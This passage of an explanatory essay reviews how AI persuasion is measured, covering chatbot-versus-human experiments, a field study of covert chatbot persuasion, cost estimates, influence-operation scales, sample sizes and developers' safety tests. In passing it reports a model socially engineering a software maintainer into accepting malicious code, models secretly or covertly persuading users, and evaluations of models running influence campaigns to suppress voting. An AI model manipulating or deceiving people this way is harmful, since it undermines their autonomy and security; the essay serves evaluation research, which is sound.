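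The effects on petition signing might not extend to decisions that demand more of people, so a 20-percentage-point increase in the share who sign doesn't imply the same increase in the share who get vaccinated. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the behaviours they measured as relatively undemanding and suggest testing vaccination or diet instead.

### Chatbots against professional fundraisers

In their comparison of AI models with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people would donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children over seven years, and asked them to use text chat to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Other participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve.

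Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p. The headline ratio of more than three to one is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from about 1.5p to 11.6p. The gap of 14.7p is much more certain, with a margin of error of about 3.4p.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people a new £1 bonus, and neither Claude's effect nor the canvassers' was still detectable. A lasting effect matters less for donations than for opinions, because a charity keeps the money it has already received, while a candidate gains nothing from an opinion that fades before election day. A persuader who can return and ask again also may not need the effect to last.

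Claude's 21p is also far more than people gave in the petition experiment, where the chat raised donations by about 5% of the bonus. The charities, models and participants differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But in the petition experiment the model was arguing for a signature, and any effect on donations was a by-product. A test that measures an action the model wasn't arguing for will probably understate the model's ability to persuade.

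#### Speed and length

The expert study also suggests why the AI did better, at least on opinions. The models wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while champion debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and delay, its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had practised against the AI and reviewed their own performance.

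The limits on speed and length cut checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The experiment restricted speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. The chat software also prevented the human experts from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, which may have slowed them more than real work would.

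Hackenburg and colleagues tested these limits only on opinions about policy. It is risky to assume that speed and length also explain the donations, because in the petition experiments information changed opinions without producing extra signatures.

The finding is also a reason to doubt that the AI's lead would hold outside a study. A paid participant will read one 294-word reply after another, but someone who receives one as an unexpected text message may not get past the first line. An AI that has to write short messages to keep people's attention would lose some of the advantage that the study measured.

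### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues in secret

The most direct test of everyday influence is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, but then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

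Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, the effects were 1 percentage point and 21 points. (If opinions followed a bell curve, shifting everyone by 0.36 standard deviations would carry at most about 14% of people across any dividing line. Many participants were therefore probably close to the line, or some moved much further than others.)

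The study is unlikely to have missed a large effect. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error would be roughly 0.05 to 0.09, depending on how well people's initial answers predicted their final ones. The true effect of the secret persuasion could be zero or around 0.12, but is very unlikely to be near 0.36.

#### Weak persuader or rare exposure?

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. This is a conclusion about risk, and it would be a mistake to read the 0.034 as a measure of how persuasive the AI is when people hear its case. The figure is an average over everyone who had the secretly persuasive chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned economic policy in eight weeks. If people who never met the argument didn't change,

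average effect = share of people exposed × average effect on those exposed.

Very different combinations give the same result:

| Share of users who met the argument | Average effect on those users |
|---|---|
| 9.4% | 0.36 standard deviations |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.034 |

The average alone is consistent with both rows. In the top row, the secret argument works as well as the open conversation on the people it reaches, but it reaches few. In the bottom row, it reaches everybody but barely works.

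Researchers could tell these cases apart by comparing users of the secretly persuasive chatbot who raised the policy at least once with users of the ordinary chatbot who also raised it. Comparing them with everyone in the ordinary group would be unfair, because people who talk about economic policy differ from people who don't. The secretly persuasive chatbot has no chance to argue until a person first raises the policy, so the two sets of people should be similar. The difference between their final opinions would then estimate how well the argument works on those who encounter it.

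Exposure can be weak as well as rare. A few sentences slipped into an answer about someone's mortgage contain less argument than a whole conversation about the policy. Much of a chatbot's effect usually disappears within a month or two, so the effect of a point made in the second week may have faded by the eighth. Demand effects may also have inflated the result of the open conversation.

The 0.36 is the best evidence that low capability doesn't explain the result. People from the same pool changed their views substantially after one conversation with an AI, so they were open to persuasion and the AI could persuade them. One particular way of delivering the argument failed. A chatbot that steered conversations towards the policy might have had more influence, though users might also have noticed and stopped trusting it. The result also covers only one policy. During an election campaign,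 when people ask chatbots about candidates, the subject would come up more often.

### What a conversation costs

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of exposure. They estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a conventional video advertisement. The chatbot estimate is lower only because the calculation treats the two methods differently.

For the advertisement, Chen and colleagues used a cost of 5 cents per showing, as campaign professionals had reported from the 2024 election. In their survey experiment, a persuasive video raised support by about 5 percentage points, measured five weeks later. Survey participants have to watch, but people at home can look away, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain outside the study. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, reducing the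 effect from 5 points to 0.05. The cost per persuaded voter is then $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100.

To estimate the chatbot's cost, the researchers paid for real conversations. A conversation on Prolific cost about $2.39. On Meta's platforms, they spent $199.74 on advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. They assumed that the chatbot's 5-point effect would carry over in full, so they divided these costs by 0.05 to get $48 and $74 per person persuaded. Offering people $1 to talk gave an estimate of $53, but this counts anyone who typed a single statement. Counting only those who typed at least two raises it to about $73.

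Applying the same discount to both methods reverses the ranking:

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisement, per persuaded voter | Chatbot, per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |
| 14% | $7 | $343–529 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |

The published comparison takes the advertisement's cost from the bottom row and the chatbot's from the top. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the exercise as a way to set bounds. The chatbot's effect should arguably be discounted less, because someone who types replies is at least paying attention. But even if the chatbot keeps its full survey effect, it is cheaper only if the advertisement keeps less than about 2% of its own, and the median expert expected seven times that. Some discount for the chatbot also seems right, because Chen and colleagues noticed that people who came from Meta engaged with it less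 than people from Prolific did.

The number of people willing to talk to the chatbot also limits the effect. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment, 73 (0.9%) typed at least two statements to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, assuming again that the effect survives in full. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, who would produce 5,500 votes if they all took part.

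The chatbot was about as persuasive as the videos in the survey experiments. It costs more to use because people have to choose to talk to it.

### Covert campaigns and the Breakout Scale

Evaluators can also make the less common mistake of concluding from a lack of likes that a model can't persuade. Reports on covert influence operations make this mistake easy. These operations use fake accounts to spread political messages while hiding the government or company behind them. Investigators can see the accounts and the reactions to them, but they rarely have survey data from the people who read the posts.

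Many investigators therefore grade how far an operation spread. A common tool is the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published in 2020. It has six categories:

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
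| 4 | Mainstream media repeat its claims |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat its claims |
| 6 | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

The scale was built to compare operations while they are still running, when nobody can know their effect on opinion. Its lower categories record who might have come across the messages. Category 6 includes real consequences, but it doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. An operation can also lose support as it spreads widely. Similarly, hostile comments on a Facebook advertisement raised engagement with it but made attitudes to its cause less favourable.

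OpenAI uses the scale in its reports on people who misuse its models. In May 2024, it described five covert operations that had used its models, for instance to write comments and articles, and placed none above category 2. The low ratings are good evidence that the operations failed to find an audience, but almost no evidence of how persuasive the texts were to anyone who read them.

Suppose an operation publishes 1,000 AI-written posts from new accounts with few followers, and each post reaches ten people, for a total of 10,000 views. At one like for every 889 appearances, the rate for the Facebook app advertisement, the posts would get about 11 likes. An investigator would see those 11 likes whether the texts persuaded 4% of readers, changing 400 minds, or persuaded nobody.

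Posts may get few reactions only because the accounts have no followers or the platform hides the posts. Counting replies instead doesn't help, since fake accounts often reply to each other to make a post look popular.

If an operation relied on a model to write posts that people would want to share, low reach suggests that the model failed at that task. But getting strangers to share a post is a different skill from changing a reader's mind, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other. Investigators also write about the operations they catch, so a more careful operation might reach more people and never appear in a report.

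### The dispute over missing evidence

By late 2026, people were debating the contrast between AI's strong persuasion results in studies and its apparent lack of effect outside them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that the best models out-persuade human experts in experiments. Tadepalli argues that the effects should be visible if every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use such a persuader, but finds no evidence of them. Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world, and writes in the subtitle that AI models "can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen", attributing the problem to attention.

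Others give more weight to signs that people have begun to use AI in this way. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, extremists using it to expand recruitment, and influence operations using it to write in many languages. During the institute's own testing, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering to persuade a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code. American campaigns have started experimenting with AI text messages, mostly to hear from voters but sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

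These cases show that people are trying to use AI for influence, but the AI Security Institute itself says they don't show how effective AI is. An employer who hires a fake applicant has been deceived, but the applicant might have got the job without AI.

Tadepalli's argument has a similar weakness, since real persuasion could easily go unnoticed. Suppose a campaign gets 20,000 people to talk to its chatbot in a state with four million voters, and 5% of them switch to its candidate and vote that way. The campaign has gained 1,000 votes, which might decide a very close race. But that is 0.025% of the electorate, and an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Neither the pollsters nor the campaign would see the effect unless the campaign had left a random group of voters uncontacted.

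The lack of visible effects is better evidence against the larger claim that AI is already moving public opinion by several points across whole countries. An effect that large would be harder to miss, although people might attribute it to other causes. Kalla's experiment, published nine days after the essay, is stronger evidence for Tadepalli's side than any lack of news stories could be, because it measured the effect of secret persuasion in ordinary use and found little. The same experiment supports the other side on capability, because a single openly persuasive conversation worked well.

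Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as skill at persuasion. Tadepalli hopes to use persuasion to learn whether AI progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to mark, such as research. If persuasion includes getting people to listen, the lack of visible effects outside studies suggests that models are still bad at an important part of it. But if it only means changing the mind of someone who is already listening, that lack may reflect only that most people don't want to spend their time arguing with a chatbot about economic policy, and it would be wrong to infer from it that models will struggle with research.

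## Which claims about a model does each design support?

"This model is persuasive" may mean that its posts get noticed, that people agree with it after a chat, or that it could decide an election. Each meaning needs different evidence. The table gives the simplest design that supports each of seven common claims. Every design assigns people to groups at random.

| Claim | Comparison group | Outcome | Timing |
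|---|---|---|---|
| Its posts attract attention | People shown other posts, with identical delivery settings | Views, likes, shares, clicks | While the posts circulate |
| It can change stated opinions | People who get a neutral chat or text | Answers to an attitude question | Straight after exposure |
| It persuades better than people | People who meet human persuaders with the same task and format | The same attitude question | Straight after exposure |
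| It persuades better than another model | People who talk to the other model, on the same issues | The same attitude question | Straight after exposure |
| The change lasts | The original control group, surveyed again | The same attitude question | Weeks or months later, preferably more than once |
| It changes behaviour | People who get a neutral chat and the same chance to act | The act itself, such as a signature or a donation | When people can act |
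| It would sway an election | Voters whom a real campaign leaves alone | Turnout and vote choice, counting people who ignored the campaign | Election day |

Evidence for one claim doesn't automatically support the claims above it. For example, a chatbot can win signatures without changing opinions. A claim that a model is more persuasive than people also needs a description of those people, since beating computer science undergraduates is easier than beating champion debaters.

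Ranking two models doesn't require a neutral control group, because its average cancels out:

(A − control) − (B − control) = A − B.

Without a control group, researchers who compare two models can't tell whether the leading one persuades anyone. Model A might finish ahead only because model B irritates people and moves them away from the position it argues for.

The claim about elections is the hardest to support. Ballots are secret, so researchers have to rely on turnout records, surveys, or results in randomly chosen districts. The effect also has to be large across the whole electorate. A voter who switches from one main candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes. If 5% of the people who talk to a chatbot switch this way, the chatbot would have to talk to 10% of all voters to move the margin by 1 percentage point, and to more if the other candidate also has a chatbot that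 wins votes back.

### What engagement data are good for

Views, likes and shares are the right data for claims about attention, and they help to estimate reach. For a chatbot, the most useful engagement metric is the number of users who discuss a political issue with it.

Engagement can also serve as a cheap screen. Suppose an evaluator has a hundred prompts and can afford to test ten of them on people. She could post something written with each prompt and pick the ten that get the most likes. The top tenth of a bell curve averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the prompts' true persuasive effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, her ten will beat a random ten by

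1.75 × 2 × (correlation between likes and persuasive effect).

That is 0.35 points if the correlation is 0.1, and 1.75 points if it is 0.5. If the correlation is negative, she would do worse than by choosing at random. In all three cases, she can't assume that the ninety rejected prompts are harmless.

Simulations are another inexpensive way to screen models. *CogManip* (2026) tests 13 models for manipulation without human participants, using GPT-4o as both the simulated user and the judge. But a simulated user may change how the tested model behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative tactics more often in synthetic dialogues than in conversations with real people.

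After release, engagement can work as an alarm. If posts from a suspicious network suddenly draw a hundred times their usual reactions, investigators have good reason to identify and survey the people seeing them. A lack of reactions is less informative, because beliefs can change without a similar change in willingness to share. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Three of the tested models raised belief by 16 to 23 points out of 100 when they argued for the theory, but the percentage of participants who said they would share a post supporting it rose by at most 9 percentage points, just short of statistical significance. When chatbots argued against the theory, that percentage fell by 24 points.

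These were mock posts that nobody published. Still, people seem to hesitate to repeat in public what they have only begun to believe. Counting posts would have missed much of these chatbots' effect on private opinion.

### How many people a comparison needs

Differences between models are usually much smaller than the effect of any one model, so they take far more people to detect. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is

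n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² × (1 − ρ²) ÷ d².

Here d is the difference to detect, σ is the standard deviation of the answers, and 1 − ρ² accounts for the smaller sample needed after asking for opinions beforehand. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%.

If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points and first and final answers have a correlation of 0.85, researchers need about 980 people per model to detect a 2-point difference between two models (2 × 7.84 × 900 × 0.2775 ÷ 4). If they ask only for the final answer, they need about 3,500 per model.

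| What researchers want to detect | People per group, with a first question | People per group, without one |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-point effect compared with a control group | 40 | 140 |
| A 2-point difference between two models | 980 | 3,500 |
| A 2-point difference between any two of four models | 1,500 | 5,400 |
| A 2-point difference that shrinks to 0.8 points after a month, when a third of people have dropped out | 9,200 | 33,000 |

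Comparing four models takes more people per model because it involves six pairs, which requires a stricter test to limit false alarms. The last row assumes that first answers predict opinions a month later as well as they predict opinions on the same day. They probably don't, so the true number is likely higher.

Small studies can easily make models look equal. With 100 people per model, researchers would miss a real 2-point difference about 85% of the time, so a result of "no significant difference" is very weak evidence that the models are equal.

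Chen and colleagues paid about $2.39 per conversation on Prolific in 2025. At that rate, testing two models on 980 people each costs about $4,700, which a large developer can afford. Expense is therefore a weak reason for using likes to compare two important models.

### Seven models compared

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (March 2026) reports two experiments, one with 12,988 people in August 2025 and another with 6,157 in November. The three researchers who ran them had also worked on the 2025 comparison of a chatbot with a video. Each participant got one of two issues, a $15 minimum wage or reduced college tuition for illegal immigrants. Some talked to one of four chatbots, typically for seven turns, while most of the control group watched an unrelated video.

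In August, the chatbots always argued for reduced tuition and against the higher wage. In November, they argued against whatever view the participant held. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each chatbot raised the share of people who took its side.

| Company and models | Tuition, August | Minimum wage, August | Tuition, November | Minimum wage, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) | 22.4 | 15.9 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
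| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3) | 20.9 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then GPT-5) | 19.0 | 11.7 | 15.8 | 14.5 |
| xAI (Grok 4 both times) | 18.8 | 12.7 | 12.0 | 10.7 |

Claude came first in every column. If the four companies' models were equally persuasive, one company would lead all four columns by chance only 1 time in 64. The individual gaps are less certain. On a single issue in August, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more, and Claude led Grok by between 3 and 4 points. The order of the models in the middle could easily be due to chance.

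Claude's lead also depends on the instructions. Half of the chatbots got a plain request to persuade, and half got the information-based prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. In November, Claude's effect was larger with the information prompt than with the plain one (20.3 points against 17.4), while GPT-5's was much smaller (11.0 against 20.4). Claude has the larger effect averaged over both prompts, but the two models tie when each is given its better prompt. Capability is arguably what a model can do when someone uses it well, and by that definition the study doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more capable than GPT-5.

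The August experiment also included a campaign video about tuition, which raised support by 13.5 points, compared with an average of 20.3 for the chatbots. Random assignment makes this a sound comparison, but the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words. In 2025, an older Claude model had only matched a three-minute video. The researchers attribute the change to the newer models, though the shorter video may explain part of it.

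A technical fault left the minimum wage campaign video blank, so the researchers took the video's effect from their earlier study and reweighted it to match the new participants. This reduced the effect from 9.7 points to 5.9, while the chatbots averaged 13.6. The comparison is weaker evidence because nobody randomly assigned people to the two experiments. All participants answered right after exposure, so the study can't support claims about lasting change.

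### Judging whether the influence is good

A chatbot could change someone's mind about a congestion charge by the same amount whether it gave her accurate traffic figures or invented them. Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx built *DeliberationBench* to judge the direction of a model's influence as well as its size. Their standard is the *deliberative poll*, in which organisers survey the opinions of a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts.

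The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls and had 4,088 people each chat with one of six models. Some people discussed a set of the proposals, while a control group discussed travel. The models acted as discussion partners and were not instructed to persuade. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chats about them, but the control group showed no such pattern.

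On a scale from 0 to 10, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but was practically unchanged after the chats. The researchers suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than political opponents do, but didn't test this.

Agreement with a deliberative poll is only modest evidence that a model's influence is good. A model could push opinion in the same direction with false claims. It could also give people important information that the poll's briefing left out, and the resulting disagreement with the poll would count against it even though its influence was better. The researchers accept that a model may move opinion by quite different means from a poll, and they don't want developers to train models to match the polls. One merit of their approach is that people who disagree about nuclear power can still agree on what a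 fair discussion of it looks like.

The study is weak as a comparison of models. It found no significant overall difference in how the six models changed opinions, but each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people. On the assumptions above, that is only enough to detect a difference of roughly 10 points or more out of 100 on a single question. Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most measures, including how compelling it was, but there was no sign that it changed opinions less.

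### What developers test

In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the document that lists the severe risks it tracks. Its system cards score how safely a model responds, which is separate from how persuasive it is. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 avoided unsafe answers 99.9% of the time when testers used a known trick to try to elicit abuse, disinformation or hate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives rates of "safe completion" for difficult conversations modelled on real use. These scores would be the same however persuasive the model's rare pieces of disinformation were.

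Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. The definition doesn't specify how large a change counts as substantial. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes manipulation among its four main risk areas, and the study by Akbulut and colleagues explains the methods behind that assessment.

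Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Besides reporting their beliefs, participants could sign a petition, invest a bonus, or give up some of it to try a food supplement. The petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned afterwards. Talking to Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs about public policy and investments more often than reading one-sided cards did, and it led more people to sign and to invest. In the health experiments, it had no clear effect on behaviour, and with one set of instructions it strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did.

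These results support claims about how Gemini affects stated opinions and small acts compared with one-sided text. They don't show that Gemini is more persuasive than other models or that the changes last. The results may not carry over to other countries, since Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Anthropic tests whether its models can run influence operations by themselves, as reported in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of an earlier card, says the model works on a simulated social media platform where moderators and opponents obstruct it. One of its tasks is to discourage people from voting. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a section on malicious influence campaigns in the card for the newer Mythos 5.2. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes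 harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities it assesses.

Anthropic's test measures some of the work involved in reaching people, but it can't measure whether the model changes anyone's mind, because a simulated platform has no voters.

| Test | Outcome | Human participants | Can safeguards hide capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safe completion | Share of answers that are safe | None | It measures safeguards, not capability |
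| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Beliefs and small acts | 10,101 | Yes, possibly in the health experiments |
| Anthropic, influence operations | Running a campaign on a simulated platform | None | Less so, because it uses a version with less safety training |
| Anthropic, election integrity | Failed and borderline responses | None | It measures safeguards, not capability |

The election test in the last row comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.

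According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's AI Act and its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. That definition favours tests with people, because counting a model's safe answers or manipulative tactics can't establish how its unsafe answers affect the people who receive them. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to their fear or guilt. But researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to find out whether a model can, so they have to use mild substitutes, such as a poor choice between two imaginary funds.

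### When a model won't try

A low score in a persuasion test may mean that the model can't persuade or that it refuses to. Costello and colleagues first tested a version of GPT-4o that developers had stripped of almost all safeguards. It raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points when it argued for them and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against them. The ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points, which isn't significantly different from 13.6, so its safeguards had hidden little or none of its ability to persuade.

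Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a conspiracy theory when told to promote it. It promoted the theory in only 21% of conversations, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. An evaluator who recorded only the intended effect would rank GPT-5.2 far below the other models, although the 14-point drop suggests that it is quite persuasive. The study had no neutral control group, but earlier experiments of this kind found almost no change among people who chatted about something else.

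Akbulut and colleagues suspect a subtler version of this problem in their health experiments. The model didn't refuse, but its built-in caution about medical subjects may have made it stick closely to its instructions. Participants found it more repetitive and less engaging on health than on policy or finance. The health cards were also unusually effective, which would make the model look weaker even if caution played no part.

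To reduce refusals, a developer can do as Anthropic does and test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has had less training to refuse. Outside researchers rarely have access to such a version, but they can choose issues that models will argue about, such as the minimum wage, where the March 2026 comparison recorded only one refusal in its two experiments. But skill at arguing about wages may not carry over to conspiracy theories.

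A third option is to estimate what the model would have done without refusing. In its biology tests, OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get an upper bound, according to the GPT-6 Astra card, as quoted in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*. Persuasion researchers could do something similar. If a model argues its side in 40% of conversations and moves people by 10 points in those and not at all in the rest, its average effect is 4 points. Assuming it would have done equally well in the rest raises the estimate to 10 points. That estimate could be too low or too high, because the model may refuse mostly in conversations where people are easier, or harder, to persuade.

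The 4-point figure describes the chatbot as the public would use it, which is what a company needs to know before releasing it. The 10-point figure is closer to what a determined group could achieve after removing the safeguards, so it matters more for deciding whether to publish the model's weights or how carefully to guard them.
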